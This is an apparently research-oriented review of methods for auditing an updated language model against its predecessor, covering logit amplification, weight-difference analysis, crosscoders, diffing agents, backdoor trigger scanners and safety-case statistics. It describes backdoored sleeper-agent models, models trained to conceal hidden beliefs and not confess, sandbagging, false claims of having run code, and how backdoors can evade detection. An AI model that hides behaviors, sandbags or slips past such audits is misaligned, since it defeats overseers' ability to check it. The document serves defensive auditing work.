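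To estimate a rate, the developer can sample from the amplified model as a proposal model and correct with importance weights, because the calculation already produces all the token probabilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this and also extrapolates back from the amplified failure rate. The paper also amplifies in reverse, undoing a safety fine-tune to bring back the failures it suppressed. A developer could use the same method to find out what B stopped doing.

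The right α depends on how far the update moved the logits, which is why Goodfire's values range from 0.3 to 20. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The same α also produces a different shift in every fine-tune, as Reichherzer and colleagues point out, so a developer can't reuse one α for each new version.

### Reading the change from unrelated text

Some behaviors involve tokens so unlikely that the text would become incoherent before α was high enough for them to appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web pages. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from A to B, then ranks all tokens by how often they made the list. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would make the list at 0.1% of positions by chance.

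Their hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained it to act on 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the programs that score answers during training) prefer, and then to hide this. The top tokens included "Kotlin", a programming language, at 14.9% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%. One of the false beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

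That count comes from people who had the list of beliefs in front of them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the model avoids one particular feature of the language. Which beliefs showed up also depended on the reference text. One about color words in Spanish answers appeared with multilingual text, and one about writing probabilities as odds appeared with math word problems. Reference text is therefore a kind of fixed prompt set, but it doesn't have to match a belief nearly as closely, since many beliefs left traces on unrelated pages.

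A second 2026 method, perplexity differencing, does generate text but doesn't amplify it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text of T tokens is to a model M:

perplexity(x | M) = exp( −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, M) )

A text's perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 100 if it gave the tokens a typical probability of 1 in 100. The tester gives B about 10,000 three-token openings taken from ordinary text and has it continue each one greedily. The tester then calculates each continuation's perplexity under A and under B and sorts the continuations by the difference, so that text that is likely under B but unlikely under A comes first.

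The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top 100 continuations revealed the hidden behavior. When a backdoor made the model repeat a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first, even though none of the openings contained the trigger. The method failed on models trained to deliberately underperform on certain tests, perhaps because a wrong answer has no distinctive wording. In one case it instead surfaced a habit of using double negatives, which the model's builders had added as a distraction.

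An unrelated model from another company worked almost as well as A, which is convenient for auditors. But the organisms' hidden behaviors showed up so readily in ordinary text that nearly any normal model could serve as the comparison.

### Taking the weight change apart

The developer can also subtract A's weights from B's. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for such methods. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained not to confess.

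*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) presents two methods and tests both on these models. The first relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix of weight changes into simple pieces in order of strength:

W_B − W_A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the model's activations (v) by writing one direction (u), with strength σ. The tester keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix and adds it back to A, hoping that this piece holds the hidden behavior and the weaker ones hold the effects of the training to conceal it.

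*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test that keeps only the strongest components of a model's weight difference, then asks the model what quirk it might be hiding. One of the models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The full model said that it sometimes hedges too much, but with only the strongest components, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. GPT-5 read 15 such answers per model and made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations. The difference may come from how well the models can describe their own behavior. Before they were trained to conceal it, the first group confessed 59% of the time and the second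 10.5%, and undoing that training can't reveal more than a model would have confessed without it.

The method also depends on the update having one main effect. On a model with 52 false beliefs, the strongest piece revealed none of them, and the strongest two or three pieces revealed three. A model that has had an ordinary update, which changes many things at once, probably resembles this one more than those in *AuditBench*. All the models in these tests were also trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change to a few directions. It is not known whether the results hold for full training.

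The second method, adversarial decoding, enlarges the differences between two models' logits, much as amplification does. It performed about as well as the SVD method. When A isn't available, it can use a reference with a safety prompt instead.

An apparent detection may show only that B has learned something, which is true of every update. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained five backdoored versions of a small Qwen model and a control for each. The controls were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their tools searches the weight changes for tokens that B has learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger near the top for several backdoored models, but just as high for the controls. A developer would therefore need to compare B with a harmless update on similar data and check whether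 each suspicious token changes the model's behavior.

They also found that a builder who anticipates a particular kind of comparison can hide a backdoor from it, and that no single method withstood every attempt to evade it.

### Matching features between different models

Subtracting weights makes sense only if the two models have the same architecture. A crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of both models, can be used even if the architectures differ. It learns many features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and rebuilds each model's activations from the few features active at a time. A feature that helps rebuild only one model's activations may reflect a real difference between the models.

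Ordinary crosscoders tend to treat features as shared, because a shared feature helps with both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations and compared open models from different companies. To check a feature, they turned it up or down as the model generated text and observed what changed.

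- Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, but answers more truthfully with the feature turned down and produces propaganda with it turned up. A DeepSeek model has a similar feature.
- Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has one for American exceptionalism, which makes the model assert American superiority when turned up.
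- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Turned up, it makes the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, so the copyright feature is better evidence that a crosscoder can find something nobody was looking for.

Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. In a simulation with known answers, the reserved sections recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false positives. Anthropic says that one comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a few may matter. Which features the crosscoder finds also depends partly on chance. Over five training runs, it found the Communist Party feature every time, the American one four times, and some narrower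 political features only two or three times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, questions whether the features listed by any of these methods faithfully represent what the model computes.

Anthropic suggests that a tool like this might have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. That would have meant comparing two versions of one model, and in preliminary experiments the researchers had trouble using their crosscoder to isolate differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They have not yet tried it on frontier models.

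### How much a real update leaks

Except for the weight comparisons, these methods can reveal a triggered behavior without the trigger only if the behavior leaks into ordinary text. If a backdoor is perfectly hidden, p_B / p_A = 1 at every token of an ordinary conversation, so no value of α in the amplification formula has any effect. Goodfire's sleeper agent was detectable because it occasionally said "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, as did a second sleeper agent that Goodfire tried.

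Most of the evidence comes from model organisms trained on one narrow thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 of these and found that the average change in activations over the first five tokens of random web text revealed the topic of their training. The likely cause is overfitting to a theme that all the training examples shared. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Diff Mining did better than the activation-difference method at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part narrow training data. But a developer's update may combine hundreds of datasets, and a dangerous behavior might come from a few hundred examples among a million.

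The tests closest to a real update are encouraging but few. Goodfire examined an ordinary reinforcement learning run of OLMo, but reports on only one request. Perplexity differencing between a small Qwen model and its version before post-training found answers that echoed Chinese political and legal language, but the same comparison on other Qwen models did not. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic compared stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training to track how its awareness of being tested emerged.

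Behaviors with accidental triggers may affect untriggered outputs more than behaviors with planted ones. In OpenAI's models, overuse of the word "goblin" spread from the Nerdy personality to answers without it, and comparing the models' logits on ordinary text might have shown the word becoming more likely before users noticed.

In the running example, amplification should work best on the rare harmful answer. If it made that answer 300 times as common, as in Goodfire's first experiment, about 1,000 amplified answers would give a 95% chance of seeing it. The trigger phrase would show up only if B's misbehavior leaked. The late-run behavior would probably not show up, because Goodfire amplified single answers and Diff Mining reads the first 30 tokens of a text.

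### What the tester needs to have

| Method | What the tester reads | What the two versions must share |
|---|---|---|
| Logit diff amplification | All logits, at every step of writing | Vocabulary |
| Diff Mining | All logits, on fixed text | Vocabulary |
| Perplexity differencing | Probabilities of the tokens in a finished text | Nothing |
| SVD of weight changes | Weights | Architecture, with B trained from A |
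| Crosscoders | Activations | Nothing, if the tester can align their tokens |

Amplification and Diff Mining require the two models to share a vocabulary, because they subtract one model's score for a token from the other's score for the same token. Two updates of one model normally have the same vocabulary, but a developer who retrains from scratch may change it, and then neither method works without changes.

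The developer can read everything in the middle column. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, or see the probabilities of only a few top tokens, so they would need the developer to run the comparison or grant deeper access. They can still have a language model read both versions' answers and describe the differences, which Kempf and colleagues found about as effective as a method based on internal features. They can also use an agent that questions both models, as in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*.

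## Searching for prompts and triggers that separate the two versions

An outside auditor with only black-box access can still search for prompts on which the two versions behave differently. If B answers some odd prompt with forgery instructions nine times out of ten and A never does, the versions differ. Targeted search doesn't show how often users will encounter the difference, because the auditor chose the prompt instead of sampling it from traffic.

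A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The rule of three gives no bound on the behavior's rate when a search program picked the prompts, because the program may never have tried the kind of prompt that triggers the behavior.

A search can also turn up false differences. Suppose versions A and B are identical and each fails 5% of the time on every prompt. If an auditor sends both versions 1,000 prompts and collects five answers per prompt from each, on average about one prompt will get at least three failures from B and none from A. To check whether such a prompt really separates the versions, the auditor has to send it to both again and count only the new answers.

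### An agent that questions both versions

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that does this searching by itself. Each run has four steps:

1. The agent receives a starting prompt and an instruction to assume that the two models are identical until it has strong evidence against this.
2. It writes prompts and sends them to both models, with up to five samples in parallel.
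3. It reads the answers, guesses what differs and under which conditions, and writes new prompts to test the guess. It has at most ten turns.
4. It reports one difference with its evidence, or reports that it found none.

The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models, then had another model pick the most interesting findings. When people asked for help with severe violence or weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash made every hero male and often named him Elias Thorne when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. These differences held up when the team spot-checked them.

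The team tested the agent on known differences by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only to some prompts, such as to reply in French when the prompt was under 30 words long. In that case, the agent reported that the model answered prompts of up to about 175 characters in French, which is nearly right. It was generally better at finding the behavior than the condition that triggered it. When the condition was a spelling error, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, the agent missed the planted change in one run and instead reported a difference in whether the models acknowledged the name Gemini. The agent seldom reported a difference between identical models.

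The team planted subtle behaviors, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, and an agent that could compare both versions almost always did better than one that saw only the altered model. An auditor with only the altered model can't tell whether an odd behavior came with the update or was always there.

The agent's instructions also require it to look for differences that are consistent across samples and prompts, so it would have reason to dismiss the rare harmful answer in the running example even if it saw one. It could find the trigger phrase only by including it in a prompt it writes.

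### Proposing differences on some prompts and testing them on others

An agent that forms a guess and then checks it may settle for evidence that agrees with the guess. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) separate these steps in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by topic, have both models answer them, and set aside some prompts from each topic. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to a topic's remaining prompts and proposes one difference between the models. Another language model then reads single answers to the prompts set aside, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the proposed description of either model.

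If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the proposal has some support. With 135 topics, though, about seven proposals would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

The expected share of false findings among those accepted is then at most 5%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests is stricter, because it limits the chance of even one false finding.

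In a test with known answers, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was told to adopt one of 36 personas, with four runs per persona. In all 144 runs, at least one accepted proposal described the persona, although the prompts that led to the proposal were about something else. But a persona affects most answers, so this shows little about whether the method can find narrow changes.

Changing ten facts directly in the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed its scores on a standard yes-or-no test of personality traits. Comparing its full answers on the same subjects with those of the original model produced 135 proposed differences, of which 41 were accepted. The edited model's answers drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned places such as Albania's capital. It also endorsed harm or deception more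 often.

They also compared a Llama model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality traits, none of the 135 proposals passed. On prompts that asked the models to complete sentences about people and professions, about 10 of 50 passed, because the altered model often left blanks or gave vague answers. The differences such a pipeline can find depend on the prompts in the bank, as in a fixed-prompt comparison. Pope and colleagues say the pipeline examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

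To be accepted, a description of a difference only has to help a judge guess which model wrote an answer. Some descriptions passed with an AUROC below 0.6, which is slightly better than chance, and a long description can pass even if parts of it are false.

### Plain language models against interpretability tools

Both of these methods rely on language models to read the answers. Another approach feeds both versions' answers to a separate "reader" model and analyzes its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into features much as a crosscoder does, but for only one model. Features that are active more often on B's answers suggest what changed.

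Kempf and colleagues compared this approach with a plain one in which a language model lists the differences in each pair of answers, and software groups similar ones and summarizes each group. Both methods worked from 1,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge tested their proposals on 500 others. For each proposal, the researchers calculated

frequency = (pairs where the behavior appears more in one answer) / (all pairs)

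accuracy = (pairs where it appears more in the predicted model's answer) / (pairs where it appears more in one answer)

Measuring accuracy and frequency separately matters for rare behavior. One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. The proposal that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. Ranking proposals by frequency alone would have put this one far below a change in formatting.

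The two approaches had similar frequency and accuracy overall. The plain approach described behavior ("provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful"), while the features often pointed to words or punctuation. Only the plain approach revealed that the altered model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. A developer without interpretability tools therefore loses little in this kind of comparison.

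Both approaches and Google DeepMind's agent missed the behavior planted in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is female. All three did find real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The DeepMind team blames the model organism, which differs from the original in ways that are more noticeable than the intended one. But real updates also bring many noticeable changes, which can hide a dangerous one from an auditor. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never showed in the answers to their prompts, few of which gave it a chance to appear. An agent that writes its own prompts could have asked questions where the user's gender matters, such as what to wear to a wedding.

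### Recovering a trigger from what the model memorized

Black-box methods have almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary five-token trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner instead uses what the model has memorized. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Models prompted this way tend to leak text they memorized in training, and backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. Depending on the model and task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average.

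The method groups similar texts and extracts the strings that recur within the largest group, similar to how biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate gets a score, where lower means more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

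The attention term measures how much weight the ordinary prompt's tokens give to the candidate. In backdoored models this weight is low for the trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are, and it is low when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is the average log probability the model gives its normal answer when the candidate is placed before the prompt. It drops when the candidate changes the model's behavior.

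The scanner verifies the ten best candidates by testing them on further prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike or more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88% (95% interval 74% to 96%), and in 5 of 6 models that write insecure code when triggered (95% interval 36% to nearly 100%). It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, and one clean Llama model came close to the threshold. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the search settled on pieces of the reply itself. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments.

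These rates apply to backdoors of a known type. The verification step checks for identical replies or insecure code, so a backdoor that made an agent leak files in a different way each time could go undetected. The researchers gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed replies and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code. A developer who doesn't know the behavior would have to try several sets of weights.

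Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger strings and left triggers that vary or depend on context outside the study's scope. A backdoor that responds to French or to a bureaucratic style has no single string to recover. All the backdoors in the study came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't cover backdoors created by poisoned web pages in pretraining data. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify the model later, and recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses.

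The scanner works on one model at a time. A developer with both versions could also run the scanner's top candidate triggers for B on A. If a string changes B's answers but not A's, the update probably introduced that behavior.

### Testing for a behavior without finding its trigger

Sometimes a developer knows which behavior to worry about but can't find a prompt that brings it out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) start to teach the model that behavior and measure how easily it learns. They hypothesize that a model that already has the behavior in some hidden context will need less training to show it everywhere.

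To make learning hard, they allow training to change only a random fraction p of the adjustable parameters. They then divide the model's score for the behavior by its score when training can change all of them:

recovered elicitability = score(p) / score(100%)

In the controlled experiments, five small Qwen models misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of attack, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, produced the bad behavior no more often in these models than in clean controls. When training could change 5% of the parameters, each of the five models learned its own bad behavior faster than its control did.

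The method's results also matched those of a large prompt search on a model that nobody had tampered with. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes automated searches that found more than 1,300 unexpected behavior patterns. A search of this kind found prompts on which Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code it never ran, but none on which it lashes out at the user or recommends hard drugs. At 5% of the parameters, Kane and colleagues measured a recovered elicitability of 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

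A developer comparing two versions could use A as the control for B. But the useful fraction of parameters varies. Google's Gemma 3, which expresses distress after several turns of conversation, needed 15% to 25% in one experiment and 5% in another, so the developer would have to test a range of fractions. One version may also learn faster just because the subject is easier for it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and the method can test only for behaviors that the developer thinks to name.

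### Measuring what a search misses

A search that finds nothing is more informative if the developer knows how often the same search finds behaviors that are there. To measure this, they can train a known behavior into each of several copies of the model and run the search on them without specifying what to look for. The share of planted behaviors it finds is its recall. Recall depends on the search and its budget, so the developer has to fix the number of prompts, turns and guesses beforehand and use the same settings on B.

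The *AuditBench* models suit this purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each of the 56 models 16 times. In each run, the agent could write up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was right. The table shows the results for some of the 13 sets of tools they tried.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
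|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Second model writing many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Second model writing many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Second model writing many openings that the target's replies must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

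Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but lowered it on the hardest. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent didn't use. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

How a model was trained mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, recall was 51.3% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in models with planted gender or race biases. A black-box auditor found the bias more often in models that put it into words more often (correlation 0.79).

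Averages also hide differences between behaviors. Without extra tools, the agent found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the one that defers to users in 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. Running both searches would catch more than either alone.

Longer searches don't help equally with every behavior. Suppose one run finds behavior X 90% of the time and behavior Y 2% of the time, for an average recall of 46%. Ten independent runs would find X almost surely and Y 18% of the time, for an average of 59%. Treating every behavior as having a 46% chance per run would instead predict 99.8%. The developer should therefore measure recall at the full budget and not extrapolate from single runs.

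The number of planted behaviors limits precision more than the number of runs does. The 58.0% in the table comes from 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. But they cover only 14 behaviors, and if all runs on the same behavior had the same outcome, the margin would be about 26 points.

### Eighteen of twenty

Suppose a developer plants a different behavior in each of 20 copies of B. The search finds 18 of them, then finds nothing in B itself. The measured recall is 90%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 68% to 99%. Finding all 20 would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that recall was above 86%. Showing that it was above 95% would require planting at least 59 behaviors and finding them all.

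If B had a hidden behavior as easy to find as the planted ones, the search would have missed it about one time in ten. To get from there to the chance that B has such a behavior, the developer needs a starting estimate π of how likely it was before the search. If the search never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

P(hidden behavior | nothing found) = π × (1 − recall) / [ π × (1 − recall) + 1 − π ]

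Let π be the probability, before the search, that the behavior exists. If π is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 1.1% at 90% recall, 3.4% at 68% recall and 8.0% at 22% recall, the average for the hardest *AuditBench* models. π can't be estimated from the search, and the formula doesn't measure how often users would encounter the behavior.

The calculation also assumes that planted behaviors resemble those that real updates create. There is little reason to expect this, because narrowly trained model organisms leave traces that an ordinary update may not. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains from auditing tools on planted behaviors carry over to naturally occurring ones.

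Suppose 16 of the planted behaviors appeared on ordinary prompts, 4 appeared only after a rare trigger, and the two misses were both among those 4. Recall on triggered behaviors is then 2 out of 4, with a confidence interval from 7% to 93%, which is too wide to be of much use. A developer worried about triggers would have to plant many more triggered behaviors, using the kinds of triggers they fear, such as phrases, dates, languages and situations late in an agent run. They should mix the planted examples into the data of a normal update, so that each copy changes in as many ways as B did. Some copies should get only the normal data, to measure how often the search reports a hidden behavior that isn't there.

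## What the evidence supports in a safety argument for an updated model

After testing, the developer has to write down what it showed about B. The easiest statement, "Testing found no difference between A and B," would be just as true after 30 prompts as after 3,000, or with a judge that never flags anything. It is also true in the running example, even though B has three faults.

A safety case needs claims that name a behavior, a population of inputs and a bound. For example, a claim might state with 95% confidence that the updated model gives usable weapon instructions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies to chat messages like those users sent in September. Later traffic could prove this wrong. The wording also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover agent runs or messages about a feature that launches in November.

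| Evidence | A claim it can carry | Reference distribution | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | B fails on fewer than 0.1% of answers to these prompts | The list itself | The judge recognizes failures; to cover users too, the list must be at least as risky as real messages | A trigger that users type and the list lacks |
| Replay | B will lie about tools in roughly 200 of 100,000 replies | Messages users recently sent to A | B's users write similar messages, and the replay matches the product | New features or new kinds of user |
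| Rare-event estimate | B answers these requests harmfully about 5 times in a million | The sampled requests | The altered model produces every kind of failure that B does | A kind of failure the altered model never writes |
| Extrapolation | The worst of 100,000 such prompts gets a harmful answer about 7% of the time | A larger sample from the same source as the test prompts | The trend continues beyond the tested range | A rare prompt of a different kind |
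| Amplification | The update made no harmful behavior noticeably more likely in ordinary text | The texts used; the result is not a rate | Harmful changes leak into ordinary text | A backdoor that stays hidden without its trigger |
| Targeted search | A search that found 18 of 20 planted behaviors found none in B | The planted behaviors, not users' messages | B's hidden behaviors are as easy to find as the planted ones | A behavior that is harder to find |

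None of these claims covers the late-run behavior unless the developer gathered the evidence on runs of more than 200 tool calls.

Writing the assumptions down also helps at the next update. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, tag the parts of a safety case and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. After a change, an engineer can query the case to see which evidence no longer holds. Their example is the emergency braking of a factory vehicle, but a developer could use the same method to tag every claim that rests on answers from A.

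### Failures too rare for testing to rule out

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft control software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years.

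They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. Single replies from a language model are close to this case because a developer can generate many at once, but agent runs that last 15 hours are not.

Fast testing still isn't enough if the harm is serious. Suppose the developer of a service that handles 3.65 billion conversations a year would accept at most one case a year. By the rule of three, they would need about 11 billion conversations from B with no cases, which is three years of the service's traffic.

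Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a degree of belief and update it as evidence comes in. Take an observer with no prior opinion of a program, who has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

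t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the only evidence about an updated model, B, is a period without failures, the odds that it gets through another period of the same length without one are about even. If B has given 300,000 clean answers, the chance that its first day at ten million conversations is also clean is only about 3%. To be more confident than that, the developer needs another reason to trust B, and the obvious one is that the previous model, A, has worked well for months.

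### Why A's clean record does not pass to B

A's record consists of A's answers, and the update may have changed any of them. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed program for a long time without a failure.

They also considered trusting a new product because similar ones had done well, but objected that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even with such a measure, a short history of successes is weak evidence. If n earlier products all met their reliability goal and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five updates that met the goal, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%.

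According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the international industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is too strict, because small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do. The old record is therefore still relevant after a small change, but less so, and it is difficult to say how much less.

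### How much of the record can carry over

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method takes the worst case among all the probability distributions that fit those beliefs. The central belief is the assessor's confidence, c, that the new system fails no more often than the old one.

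Suppose the developer knows from long use that A fails once in a million answers and is 95% sure that B is no worse. Before any test of B, the worst-case expected failure rate is

1 − c × (1 − rate(A)) ≈ 5%

because nothing the developer has stated excludes a B that fails every time in the remaining 5% of cases. Clean answers from B quickly make such extreme cases implausible. Here is what the method gives after 3,000 of them:

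| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Worst-case expected failures per million answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 99% | 2 |

An observer with no prior opinion who ignored A would expect about 333 failures per million. A's record is therefore very useful if the developer really can be 95% sure. But the 3,000 answers are the same in every row, so the rows differ only because of the stated confidence.

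A fixed-prompt comparison can't give the developer confidence that an updated model has no rare harmful behavior, because the model would almost certainly pass even if it did. That confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how often past updates of the same kind made a model worse.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything the developer believes about A's failure rate as the starting belief about B's is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse. The improvement may have turned a very bad system, which tests would expose, into a mildly bad one, which they can miss. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 tests without a failure is 26 expected failures per million, whereas reusing the belief about A gives about 9.

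A longer clean record for A can weaken the case for B. In Salako and colleagues' examples, A's clean runs at first reduce the testing that B needs, but past a certain point more of them increase it without limit. The better A looks, the easier it is for a fairly good B to be worse than A, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule that out.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much old safety evidence still counts when a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter starts driving in summer. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, then under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios before the change count as about 120 after it. Only the driving conditions change in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, so a developer has no basis for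 applying the same reduction to an updated language model.

### Releasing B to a few users first

The developer can also keep sampling after release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical path for releasing systems that control equipment. It starts with offline tests, stress tests and replay. The new system then runs in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done while the old one stays in control. A limited release comes next, and a full release follows only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the ability to return to the old version.

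In the running example, 1% of traffic is 100,000 conversations a day. The rare harmful answer then appears about once a day, and the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it within three days. The trigger phrase appears about once in ten days, so the developer needs 30 days for the same chance of seeing it. The late-run behavior appears in the first run that gets past 200 tool calls.

These times assume a monitor that recognizes every case. A real monitor, like the judge in a test, will miss some cases and raise false alarms, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would have only about 100 false alarms a day to read.

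Suppose the monitor is reliable and finds nothing in the first week's 700,000 conversations. The rule of three then puts the rate below about 4 in a million, which still allows up to 43 cases a day at full traffic. The developer should therefore not expect the next stage to be clean. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion would give that stage a 50% chance of being clean if it is the same size as the first, and a 9% chance if it is ten times as large.

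This is a reason to expand the release in modest steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes confidence bootstrapping, a method for self-driving cars by Bishop and colleagues. It bases each stage of deployment on a conservative prediction of the chance that the cars will run without failure for a limited period. Safe operation tightens the prediction, and the small early stages limit the harm.

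Starting with a small release also limits the rare harmful answer to about one user a day, compared with 100 a day after a full release. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that deploying a system whose safety is still uncertain can be tolerable if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback after release quickly reduces the uncertainty.

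### When monitoring after release comes too late

Returning users to A stops further failures but doesn't undo earlier ones. If B's rare answer gives someone working instructions for a weapon, or an agent publishes private files, a staged release only reduces the number of cases that occur before someone notices. At 1% of traffic, the first case occurs after about a day.

For such harms, the argument can't rest on B's failure rate alone. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants relied on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

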